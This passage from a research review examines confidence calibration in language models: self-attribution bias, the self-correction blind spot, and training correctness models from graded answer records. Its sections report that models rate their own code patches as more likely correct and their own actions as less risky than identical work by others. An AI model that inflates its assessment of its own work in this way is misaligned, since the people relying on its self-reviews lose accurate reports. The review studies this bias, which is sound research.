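Confidence rose significantly for every model with every measure. It rose by only 0.015 when Llama 3.1 70B gave percentages, but by 0.461 when Qwen3 30B chose phrases. Average rises were between 0.075 and 0.196 on arithmetic problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. The confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also rose on MMLU, by 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222 for the three measures, so the bias isn't limited to small open models.

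The two prompts differed slightly. For percentages and phrases, the researchers asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Other studies have found that naming the author has little effect, so the wording probably explains only a small part of the rise. The number of turns is harder to rule out as a cause, because the user's version was a single message and the other was spread over three turns.

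Models were less confident in an answer when it was attributed to the user than when it was presented as their own. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' opinions, would have had the opposite effect, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reasonably conclude that something else had more influence. However, the user in this experiment never endorsed the answer. The message only supplied it and asked for a rating, which gave the model little opinion to agree with. A model could show ownership bias here and still give in to a user who insists on a mistake.

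Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model is more confident in an answer in its own turn because it would have given a different one if its confidence had been low. But the researchers chose the answer, and it was wrong three times out of four. The reasoning would make some sense if the model had chosen the answer, since models tend to give the answer to which they assign the highest probability. Even then, the choice would add no information to what the model already had, so treating it as further evidence would count the same information twice.

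Ownership bias is only part of the reason chat models are overconfident. In a separate test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration from the probabilities that models gave to the four answer options. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant raised ECE by 0.131 on average. Adding the chat format raised it by another 0.027.

### What the lower error says about resolution

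Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. The models were too confident in both cases. When confidence is this high, almost anything that lowers it will also lower ECE, even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

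The results fit this pattern closely. For percentages, moving the answer to the user's turn lowered average confidence by 0.181 and ECE by 0.179. For phrases, the reductions were 0.268 and 0.261. We therefore learn almost nothing from the improvement in ECE except that confidence fell.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report AUROC or any other separate measure of resolution. Their Brier scores partly reflect resolution. Rating every option at 25% would give a Brier score of $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. On average, only the phrases beat this score, and only when the answer appeared as the user's. The other two measures did worse even then, although correcting their scale might reveal useful information in them.

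For some models, the bias did more than add the same amount to every rating. If a set of ratings has average overconfidence $b$, adding a constant $c$ to all of them changes the Brier score by

$$\Delta\text{Brier} = 2bc + c^2$$

When Qwen3 4B chose phrases to express its confidence, its average confidence was 0.416 higher for answers presented as its own than for the same answers presented as the user's. Its ECE for the user's answers was 0.134, and average overconfidence can't exceed ECE, so raising every rating by 0.416 would have increased the Brier score by at most 0.284. The Brier score actually increased by 0.416, from 0.060 to 0.476, so some ratings must have risen much more than others.

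In a plot of all the models' ratings, some wrong options that were rated near zero as the user's answers were rated up to 60% as the model's own. If right options were still rated higher than these, the order would be unchanged, and so would AUROC. The experiment clearly shows that ownership raises confidence and worsens calibration, but it doesn't show how ownership affects resolution.

### Rating code in the conversation that produced it

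Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured resolution in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked models to write patches for problems in real software projects and then rate, on a ten-point scale, how likely each patch was to be correct. Each project's tests showed whether a patch worked. The model rated its patch in the same turn in which it wrote it, in its next turn, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message.

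When the model rated patches in a new conversation, AUROC was 0.99, so a correct patch almost always received a higher rating than an incorrect one. AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated a patch in the turn that produced it, and to 0.92 in the next turn. It fell because ratings rose most for incorrect patches, which made them harder to distinguish from correct ones. A uniform rise would have left AUROC unchanged. Ratings of correct patches may have risen less partly because they were already near the top of the scale.

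The paper is not entirely clear about which model gave the baseline ratings. Its text describes the AUROC of 0.99 as the baseline for models rating their own code, but the caption of the figure that shows the ratings contrasts GPT-5 rating its own code with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code. Elsewhere, the text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater and gives another AUROC of 0.99, for another model's code that appeared in the rater's own turn.

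If GPT-5 rated the same patches both in a new conversation and in its own turn, the fall in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 isolates the effect of presentation. If the 0.99 came from Claude Sonnet 4, that model might just be better at judging code. The text supports the first reading, but an independent replication that clearly identifies the rater would be useful, especially since these figures do not cover all ten models in the study.

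In a broader comparison, Khullar and colleagues had models rate one another's patches as well as their own. Moving a patch from the user's turn to the rater's previous turn raised its correctness rating most when the rater had written it, which makes it less likely that the choice of rater explains the whole effect. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Self-Attribution Bias*, which presents the same study, models showed little leniency towards their own patches in a new conversation. A general preference for their own coding style therefore can't explain the result.

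Another commenter noticed that almost all the models rated GPT-5's patches lower than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. This is strange if the ratings track quality as closely as an AUROC of 0.99 suggests. The researchers had also selected problems that an older Llama model failed to solve, so the near-perfect baseline may not hold in ordinary code review. That would not remove the difference between the two ways of presenting a patch, but it makes its size less certain.

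Models also tended to rate actions as less risky when the actions were presented as their own. Letting a model reason more did not reliably reduce this bias.

### Telling the model who wrote the answer

Khullar and colleagues put the same patches in the user's turn and either told the model that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't say who had. Across these three conditions, each model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The ratings changed much more when a patch the model had written appeared in the model's own turn.

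A larger study also found only a small effect. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave models identical prompts except for a line saying who had written the proposed answer. Averaged over 40 model versions, ratings of the answer's reliability were 0.105 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7 when the line named the model itself instead of another model. That is less than 2% of the scale's range. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' main experiment, the average rises were 16% to 27% of the range of their scale.

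Compared with answers that had no named author, ratings were 0.058 points higher when the line named the model itself and 0.047 points lower when it named another model. About half of this small gap may therefore come from marking other models' answers down rather than from favouring the model's own, although the 0.047-point difference was too uncertain to rule out zero.

Higher ratings did not clearly make models less likely to correct mistakes. In one comparison, 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer, regardless of the supposed author, but the errors may have been too easy for any bias to show. Satla and Nagaraj therefore also tested three groups of models on 60 harder public questions. When the proposed answer was wrong, the groups' final accuracy was 0.11, 1.48 and 0.21 percentage points higher if the models were told it was their own than if they were told it was another model's.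 None of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. In the first group, models were 1.4 points less accurate after seeing a wrong answer labelled as their own than after seeing one with no named author.

Satla and Nagaraj leave two explanations open. A label might change the number a model reports without changing how it decides what is right, or it might matter only when the evidence is too weak to settle the question. Testing models on questions that range from obvious to nearly undecidable would help distinguish these explanations. If the second is right, the label should affect corrections more as the questions get harder.

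### Errors that models correct for users but not for themselves

Models also treat mistakes differently depending on whose turn they are in. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error into either the user's message or the start of the model's reply. In the simplest case, the error is answering 3 to 1 + 1. The model typically points out the error and gives the right answer when it is in the user's message, but often ends its reply without correcting it when the error is in its own turn.

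Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of errors corrected in the model's own turn}}{\text{share of errors corrected in the user's turn}}$$

It is zero if the model corrects errors equally often in both places, and 1 if it never corrects them in its own turn. Across 14 open models that do not write out extended reasoning before they answer, the average was 64.5%. The share of replies that reached the right answer varied with the task:

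| Task | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models therefore had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they had left uncorrected.

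This does not mean that they were highly confident in those errors. Nobody asked them to check the answer in their own turn, and a reply that ends with an answer looks complete. A user's message needs a response, so the model has an occasion to comment on the mistake. "Wait" creates a similar occasion because a reply would not naturally end there. Tsui's results show that models fail to correct errors they are able to correct, which could happen with or without a rise in confidence. A model might leave an answer uncorrected even if, when asked, it would give that answer only a 10% chance of being right.

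Tsui traces the blind spot mainly to training data. In five common collections of example replies, the typical reply contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two collections produced by reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, the typical reply contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot.

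To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and its blind spot fell by 76% on average. On arithmetic word problems, it corrected 2% of the errors in its own turn before the training and 36% afterwards. Over 98% of the examples came from subjects other than mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more arithmetic.

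A model's internal states also differ measurably depending on whose turn contains the error. Tsui recorded the states of two small models at the end of the same error, once in the user's turn and once in the model's own, and calculated the average difference. Shifting a model's state in the direction of the user-turn average led it to correct more of the errors in its own turn. For Llama 3.1 8B on word problems, the share corrected rose from 2% to 26%, while an equally large shift in a random direction had no effect. The model corrected 65% when the error was in the user's turn, so this difference is only part of the explanation. "Wait" hardly moved the internal states in the same direction and seems to work in another way.

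Tsui does not claim that the internal difference represents authorship. Text in the assistant's turn differs from text in the user's turn in both its apparent author and its position in the conversation, and the design can't separate the two. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment has the same problem.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They describe how a small disturbance in the model's internal state $h$ changes as the model produces more text. Each step has a matrix of sensitivities, and multiplying the matrices gives the effect over $T$ steps:

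$$F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ is the size of this product's largest eigenvalue. Roughly, disturbances fade if $\rho$ is below 1 and persist or grow otherwise. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a blind spot exists exactly when $\rho \geq 1$, because the model's own error then carries forward into its later judgments. They report $\rho$ values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models.

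Petrova and Vejsiu's theory does not fit the experiment it is meant to explain. It treats an error in the model's turn as a disturbance of the model's internal state and an error in the user's turn as ordinary text, but Tsui inserted both as text. The theory also has trouble explaining the effect of "Wait". It says a word can trigger correction only if the word's effect on the internal state exceeds $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. The theory predicts a blind spot only when $\rho \geq 1$, but the threshold is then zero or negative, so any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in that range, and they check it against the "Wait" result using $\rho = 0.95$, where the theory predicts no blind spot. Tsui's explanation has much better support, because changing the training data changed the behaviour.

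### Does the model have to have written the answer?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models became much more confident in answers that the researchers had inserted. But Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was often weak or absent unless the model had produced the text itself, which they think suggests that models recognise their own work in some way. Such recognition could not explain why a model becomes more confident in a wrong option that it would never have chosen.

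Neither the choice of models nor the subject matter can fully explain why the two studies disagree. They used mostly different models, but both included Gemma 3 27B. Khullar and colleagues worked mainly with code and other long outputs, but they also found the effect on MMLU questions, though it was weaker and less consistent than in their main experiments.

The design of the multiple-choice tests may explain more of the gap between the two studies' results. Khullar and colleagues had the model rate every option, choose one and then rate them all again. The model also chose an option in the baseline, although nothing in the prompt described that option as its own. If choosing an answer is enough to raise confidence in it, the baseline already included some of the bias, and the measured difference would be too small. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' user version, the model did not choose an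 answer.

The length of the answer may also matter. Nothing about the letter "B" shows who wrote it, so its position in the assistant's turn is the only clue to its source. A long patch contains many choices of names and structure that may differ from what the rater would have written. Kadavath and colleagues' models could not tell their own words from text written by others, but the newer models in Khullar and colleagues' study might be able to, at least for code. If so, that would explain why position is enough for short answers while authorship matters more for long ones. Neither study tested this directly.

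The two kinds of result are also not entirely separate. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier workshop abstract on the same bias, calls it robust across domains. The later paper emphasizes whether the model produced the text, but still reports some effects for text the model did not produce.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' data could help settle the question. They compared correct options with incorrect ones, but did not compare the option each model would have chosen with the other three. Confidence should rise mainly for the option the model would have chosen if it needs to recognise an answer as its own, but should rise for the others too if the answer's position in the conversation is enough. The comparison would have to account for confidence in a model's preferred option often starting near the top of the scale. For code, an equivalent test would have the model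 rewrite other models' patches in its own style, then show it the results.

### People who reject their own arguments

The experiments with doctors and nurses could not fully separate having made a decision from knowing that it was one's own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used deception to separate the two. People gave arguments for their answers to a series of reasoning problems, then evaluated what they believed were other people's arguments about the same problems, although one of them was their own.

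Among those who did not notice that the argument was their own, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected it. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong. Believing that the argument was someone else's therefore seems to have made them more critical and better at telling good arguments from bad ones. This resembles better resolution in confidence judgments, although people accepted or rejected arguments and did not rate how likely the answers were to be right.

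Trouche and colleagues excluded the participants who said they had noticed the switch, about half of the total, according to Discover's article about the research, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Those who noticed tended to have done well on the logic problems. The people who remained may have paid less attention to the problems or to their own answers, so the percentages can't be applied to people in general. Someone who barely thought about an argument the first time might also reject it on a second reading, even if they knew it was theirs.

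The closest parallel with language models is Khullar and colleagues' experiment, where the judge and the text stay the same and only the apparent source changes. Both people and models were more critical when the text seemed to come from another source, especially when it was wrong. The causes may differ, though, because people were told whose argument they were reading, whereas telling a model who wrote an answer hardly changes its ratings.

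### Presenting a model's answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a remedy: copy the model's answer into a user's message before asking how confident the model is. This requires no further training or access to the model's internal workings. When models stated their confidence in phrases, it roughly halved ECE, from 0.501 to 0.240, and brought it below the 0.340 average for the same models before they were trained as assistants. When they stated it in percentages, ECE remained very high at 0.429.

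If the only aim is better calibration, another method is to correct the model's ratings using a record of its earlier answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not compare their remedy with this kind of correction. Moving the answer needs no such record, but the lower ECE alone does not show that it would improve on corrected ratings.

Moving the answer is easier to justify if it also improves resolution, which such a correction can't do. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that moving the answer does so for code. They recommend putting the work in a new conversation instead of asking the model about it in a follow-up question. A follow-up takes less compute, since the model can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation, but the model may miss more faulty patches.

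How the answer is moved probably matters. Adding a sentence that attributes it to someone else is unlikely to be enough, because such labels changed ratings very little. It also seems wise to keep the user's message neutral. The user in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study did not defend the answer, and a message that did might replace ownership bias with sycophancy.

To find out whether a model needs this remedy, developers should test the model on work it has just produced. Khullar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 for code by other models, even when the code appeared in the rater's own turn. A test that used only such code would have missed the fall to 0.89.

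Moving an answer into a user's message can't give a model knowledge it lacks. Most of the errors in Tsui's main experiment had been inserted, and many were easy to spot. When Tsui showed three small models their own real mistakes in a user's message, the models corrected only 4% to 11% of them, depending on the model and the task. Tsui treats this as the minimum share of their own mistakes that the models knew enough to catch. The models may believe the remaining mistakes wherever they read them.

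## Can a model tell how far to trust stated confidence, its own or another model's?

A model, like a person, can check another speaker's "90% sure" by answering the question itself, if it knows the subject, or by looking at the speaker's track record. Judging the stated confidence, rather than the answer, requires knowledge of the speaker.

Very few studies directly test whether models can judge a confidence report. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review, lists models' ability to assess the quality of their own confidence judgments as unstudied. The nearest test is in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), where a model rates how sure it is that its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. The researchers estimate internal confidence from how consistently the model's sampled responses agree, so a model that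 makes the same mistake every time and claims 100% confidence counts as a perfect match. The rating therefore concerns whether the model reports its certainty faithfully, not whether that certainty deserves trust.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which one model sees another's stated confidence and judges whether it is too high. Researchers have instead studied parts of this task, such as predicting which answers are right and using a record of someone's past accuracy.

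### What a record has to contain

The assessor needs to know how often the speaker was right at each confidence level. Let $r_m(p)$ be the share of correct answers among those to which speaker $m$ gives confidence $p$. The stated confidence is too high by

$$p - r_m(p)$$

and too low if this is negative. The assessor has to estimate $r_m(p)$ from $n$ graded answers, and the estimate has a standard error of

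$$\sqrt{\frac{r_m(p)\,\big(1-r_m(p)\big)}{n}}$$

Suppose the speaker is right 80% of the time when claiming 90% confidence. After 25 such answers, the standard error is 8 percentage points, so the assessor can't yet tell whether 90% is too high. After 100 answers, it is 4 points, and the 10-point gap begins to be distinguishable from chance.

To be a useful guide to a speaker's confidence, past answers also have to resemble the new one. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. An assessor who had seen only the speaker's answers to easy questions would therefore adjust its confidence upward on hard questions, when it should be adjusted downward.

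Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can shift a model's stated confidence in the same answer enough to change decisions that depend on a confidence threshold (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026). A record of the model's stated confidence collected with one prompt may therefore mislead an assessor who uses another.

### Borrowing confidence from another model

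The earliest work on this problem used no record. In 2023, GPT-4 stated its confidence when asked, but users could not see the probabilities it assigned to its answers. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) took the answer from GPT-4 and the confidence from Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose probabilities were visible. Llama 2 answered the question itself without seeing GPT-4's answer, and its probability for its own answer served as the confidence in GPT-4's.

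Across 12 sets of questions, this surrogate confidence had an average AUROC of 0.657 for GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.646 for the confidence GPT-4 stated. The difference was far larger for GPT-3.5 (0.708 compared with 0.514). The method works because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, so it doesn't require information about how GPT-4 tends to answer.

GPT-4's stated confidence was more useful than the small difference suggests. GPT-4 gave exactly 0.9 on half of the questions and used only eight different values, so many answers were tied. Shrivastava and colleagues broke the ties by adding 0.1% of Llama 2's probability to GPT-4's figure. This hardly changed the numbers, but AUROC rose to 0.692. That is better than either source alone, so GPT-4's stated confidence must have contained information that Llama 2's probability lacked.

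Because GPT-4 uses so few confidence levels, a record of its accuracy at each level would be easier to build. Half of its answers would count towards the estimate for 0.9. But nobody could use the record to tell which of those answers were wrong.

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) used graded answers to train LLaMA-2 and Mistral models to estimate the probability that an answer was correct. Training on about 1,000 graded examples was enough to beat methods that relied on prompting or repeated sampling. Further examples helped less after about 5,000.

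Kapoor and colleagues tested whether the models had learned only which kinds of question tend to go wrong. They gave the example of a friend, Alice, who speaks many languages with varying success. Someone with a record of her mistakes in each language could guess how likely she is to slip without understanding a word. The researchers replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so that a model could learn nothing beyond which kinds of question tended to go wrong. A model trained this way did surprisingly well, but much worse than one trained on the real answers, so the original models had also learned to check answers against questions.

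The assessor did not have to be the model that gave the answers. Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did.

Kapoor and colleagues also showed people a model's answers with different kinds of confidence scores. People relied more on the answers when informative scores were high, but generally ignored randomly generated scores. The result is preliminary because only about 20 people saw each kind of score. Still, the experiment comes closer to testing second-order judgment than most experiments on models do, because participants had to decide whether the scores were worth using.

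### Learning from eight models' records

Xiao and colleagues, whose tests of self-prediction found little private information, went on to pool the records of several models. They collected eight models' answers to MMLU questions and had another model grade them against the correct answers. They then trained Qwen3-8B on all eight records to produce a correctness model. Each training example contained the question, the name of the model that answered, its full response and the grade. For a new answer, the output is the probability that the correctness model gives to "yes" when asked whether the response is correct:

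$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question},\ \text{response},\ \text{name of the answering model})$$

A correctness model doesn't receive the answering model's stated confidence as a separate input, though the response may contain phrases such as "I believe". It therefore doesn't judge the stated confidence directly, but a person can compare that confidence with the correctness model's estimate. If the correctness model gives an answer a 60% chance of being right and the answering model claimed 90%, the claim looks too high.

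Xiao and colleagues compared the pooled model with eight versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained only on the record of the model it judged. The pooled model predicted success more accurately for all eight, by 2.22 percentage points on average, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. The table shows ECE and AUROC for five models. The pooled training data included nothing from the last two. A model's own confidence here is the probability it gives to "yes" without any training on graded answers.

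| Model judged | Its own confidence (ECE, AUROC) | Qwen3-8B trained on its record | Qwen3-8B trained on eight records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | – | 0.017, 0.857 | 0.023, 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | – | 0.037, 0.811 | 0.029, 0.865 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.200, 0.584 | – | 0.025, 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.042, 0.643 | 0.026, 0.853 | 0.017, 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.073, 0.861 | 0.022, 0.876 | 0.029, 0.877 |

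For Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than the assessor, the pooled model lowered ECE from 0.073 to 0.029. But AUROC rose only from 0.861 to 0.877, so Qwen3-32B's own confidence already separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the pooled model did. The pooled model mostly improved the level of confidence, and a simple correction based on Qwen3-32B's past answers might have done the same.

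Llama3-70B is a different case, because its own confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But the comparison is uneven, because the pooled model had trained on graded answers, including Llama's, and Llama had not. It therefore can't show whether another model would judge Llama's answers better than Llama would after the same training.

Qwen3-8B judged its own answers with an AUROC of 0.835 when it learned only from its own record, and 0.867 when it learned from the records of all eight models. This suggests that the skill does not depend mainly on introspection. But the pooled model also learned from about eight times as many graded answers, so some of the improvement may come from the additional examples.

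Most of what the correctness model learned seems to apply to every speaker rather than to the weaknesses of particular ones. Xiao and colleagues trained a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, so that it couldn't recognise a model by its writing style. Removing the model's name as well lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.852 to 0.847. Even without names, the version trained on several models' pooled answers beat versions trained on a single model's answers, which had an accuracy of 74.5% and an AUROC of 0.810. It had mostly become better at checking answers by using its own knowledge to re-answer the questions.

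Accuracy also rose when the correctness model was given the full response instead of only the chosen option. The improvement may come partly from hedging and partly from the explanation, but the comparison doesn't separate the two.

### Moving a record to new questions

A correctness model trained on MMLU transferred less well to TriviaQA than to answers from unfamiliar models. It ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a model trained on them (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its probabilities matched actual accuracy less closely (ECE 0.105 against 0.023).

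Xiao and colleagues then used 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, to fit a curve from the model's probabilities to the share of answers that were correct. ECE fell to 0.031 and AUROC stayed at 0.896. The curve uses only past confidence and past results, not the question or the answer, so it is the purest example in this research of judging a confidence report from a record. Like any such correction, though, it does not improve resolution.

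A model can also use a record of past answers in its prompt, without being trained on it. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the five most similar answers from Gemma3-27B's past, with their grades, then asked how likely a new answer was to be correct. Qwen3-32B's AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.796 and its ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.119. Qwen3-8B did not improve with the same kind of examples, so a model may need to be capable enough to use them. Even with the examples, Qwen3-32B's estimates were still far less well calibrated than those of the trained correctness model.

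These results favour learning from a record over untrained introspection, but a model's own signals may still be useful once it has a record. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether adding the answering model's stated confidence to the inputs would improve the correctness model, though the gain from combining GPT-4's confidence with Llama 2's suggests that it might.

### Confidence as a trait of the model

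If each model has a characteristic level of confidence, a stated confidence of, say, 85% may depend more on which model gave it than on whether the answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) reports an extreme example. Six models read three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and had to match them to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer and the oldest the most casual. The table gives accuracy and average confidence when the models saw the answers without any background, and the correlation between confidence and correctness across four versions of the task.

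| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.015 |

Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and only slightly. Each model's ratings stayed within a fairly narrow range, so Lee concludes that stated confidence was a far more reliable guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was correct. GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence was practically no help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

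The task was very narrow, since all 3,225 scored responses concern the same three texts. Lee used these texts because their style misleads about age. A model that relies on style will be most confident when it is wrong on such texts, much like a rational person taking Dorst's misleading quiz. There is therefore no reason to expect the same correlations on ordinary questions. The correlations also treat the three ratings in a session as independent, although each match limits the others.

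Broader evidence supports the same conclusion, though less dramatically. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 frontier models for yes-or-no confidence judgments on six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were harder and differed mainly in how easy a question had to seem before they claimed confidence, so a more confident model was not necessarily a better one. When Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which all models agreed, the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed.

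Mathematics was an apparent exception, because the reasoning models tried to solve the problems when asked about their confidence. This can produce useful estimates, but it isn't evidence that a model can estimate its own ability without trying the problems.

Comparing two models' stated confidence is risky even when both are accurate. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. An assessor who switches from one model to its successor may have to start a new record of how often the new model is right at each level of stated confidence.

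*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) seems to conflict with this, since it found that overconfidence depended on the task and was not a single property of a model. The two findings can both hold if stated confidence is a stable trait of the model while accuracy varies by task. A model whose stated confidence is about 85% on every task will be overconfident where it gets 30% right and underconfident where it gets 95% right. An assessor therefore can't correct for this by taking ten points off every confidence level the model states.

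### Stereotypes in place of a record

Without a track record, a model may judge an answer by the kind of person who supposedly gave it. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, had Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o read ten science questions and estimate how many they could answer correctly, then answer the questions in a separate step. The models repeated both tasks in the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person.

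Xu and colleagues compared the error in the estimate for the role with the error in the model's estimate for itself. With $\hat{s}$ for an estimated score and $s$ for the real one, their measure is

$$(\hat{s}_{\text{role}} - s_{\text{role}}) - (\hat{s}_{\text{self}} - s_{\text{self}})$$

It was positive for experts and negative for laymen with all three models. For a randomly chosen person, it was negative with Llama and GPT-4o and close to zero with Claude. The real scores hardly changed from role to role, so the differences between roles came from the estimates.

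The label changed the model's estimate of its score, even though the "layman" was the same model and answered about as well as before. A low estimate would be sensible for a real layman, since most people do badly on expert-level physics, but the models never estimated the scores of actual people or other models. The experiment therefore shows how labels affect confidence rather than how well models judge others.

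Demographic labels had similar effects. Llama and Claude gave lower estimates in female roles than in male ones, and lower estimates for people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than for those in between, though accuracy differed little. GPT-4o's estimates varied much less. The results for race are harder to interpret because the paper describes the Asian role as more confident than others in one place and as especially underconfident in another.

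Xu and colleagues also found that models were less overconfident when they estimated their score without answering the questions. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4o estimated that it would get 25% right and got 36%. When it answered each question and stated its confidence together, it averaged 87% confidence and got 31% right. But the method also lowered estimates that had been accurate. On college biology, where Llama got 90% right, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 1.4 to 17.1 percentage points. The method may have improved calibration on hard questions largely by making the models less confident about everything.

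### When a model already knows how reliable a source is

An accurate record helps an assessor only if the assessor uses it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues that separates misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct estimate of it. Several experiments suggest that models are prone to the second failure.

The right response to an adviser of known accuracy is simple to calculate. On a question with two options, advice from someone who is right with probability $a$ should change the odds of an answer like this:

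$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{a}{1-a}$$

if the adviser agrees with the answer, and divide the odds by the same ratio if the adviser disagrees. A model that is 80% confident and hears disagreement from an adviser who is right 80% of the time should end up at 50%. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared models' changes in confidence with this kind of ideal. Supporting advice had only slightly too much influence, but opposing advice moved confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, even though the prompt stated how accurate the adviser was.

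Models also struggle to act on such figures. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), seven open models could either answer a question or consult an expert, given the expert's accuracy and the points deducted for consulting. They compared numbers accurately when that was the whole task, but when they had to use the accuracy and the deductions to work out which action would score higher, they chose correctly on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. All seven sometimes asked for help when it was certain to lower their score.

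Models may ignore a peer's track record altogether when they can see its current reasoning. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models the answers of two peers over five earlier rounds, in which one peer was always right and the other always wrong. They trained the models to answer new questions with help from both peers, then reversed the peers' roles without warning. A model that relied on the record should then have adopted the formerly reliable peer's wrong answers. When the models could see the peers' reasoning, however, accuracy hardly changed, falling from 86.5% to 81.1% in one case and rising from 86.5% to 89.2% in another. The models were responding to the current answers and had learned little about which peer to trust.

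Ignoring the record did no harm when one peer gave a correct solution that the model could recognise. But when both peers were wrong, accuracy dropped to between 20% and 49%, so the models' own judgment was not good enough to do without the record.

The model did considerably better when it had to write a profile of each peer before seeing the new question. On a set of programming problems where peers gave only their answers, an untrained Qwen 2.5 3B went from 50.0% to 75.7%. The peers in these experiments were perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable and stated no confidence. A real speaker who is right 80% of the time when claiming 90% confidence would be much harder to profile.

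Debates between models come closer to the missing experiment, because each model sees the other's confidence. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that raw confidence scores often failed to show which model knew more. In one debate between GPT-4o mini and a Phi model, correcting the scores beforehand raised final accuracy from 80.1% to 83.5%, so the models had evidently not made the whole correction themselves. Another correction method lowered GPT-4o mini's scores so much that Phi looked more confident even when only GPT-4o mini was right.

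Even well-calibrated confidence scores may not be enough. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) warns that models may ignore one another's confidence or respond to it badly, so it trains them both to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence other models state.

Confidence expressed in words can also affect a model that should be judging something else. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that phrases signalling certainty or doubt changed how five models graded answers. When judging how well a response followed instructions, the models tended to prefer neutral wording to emphatic certainty. They had no record showing that emphatic answers were more often wrong, so they had little basis for treating emphasis as a sign of overconfidence. Larger models were less easily swayed.

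### Can a model say what swayed its answer?

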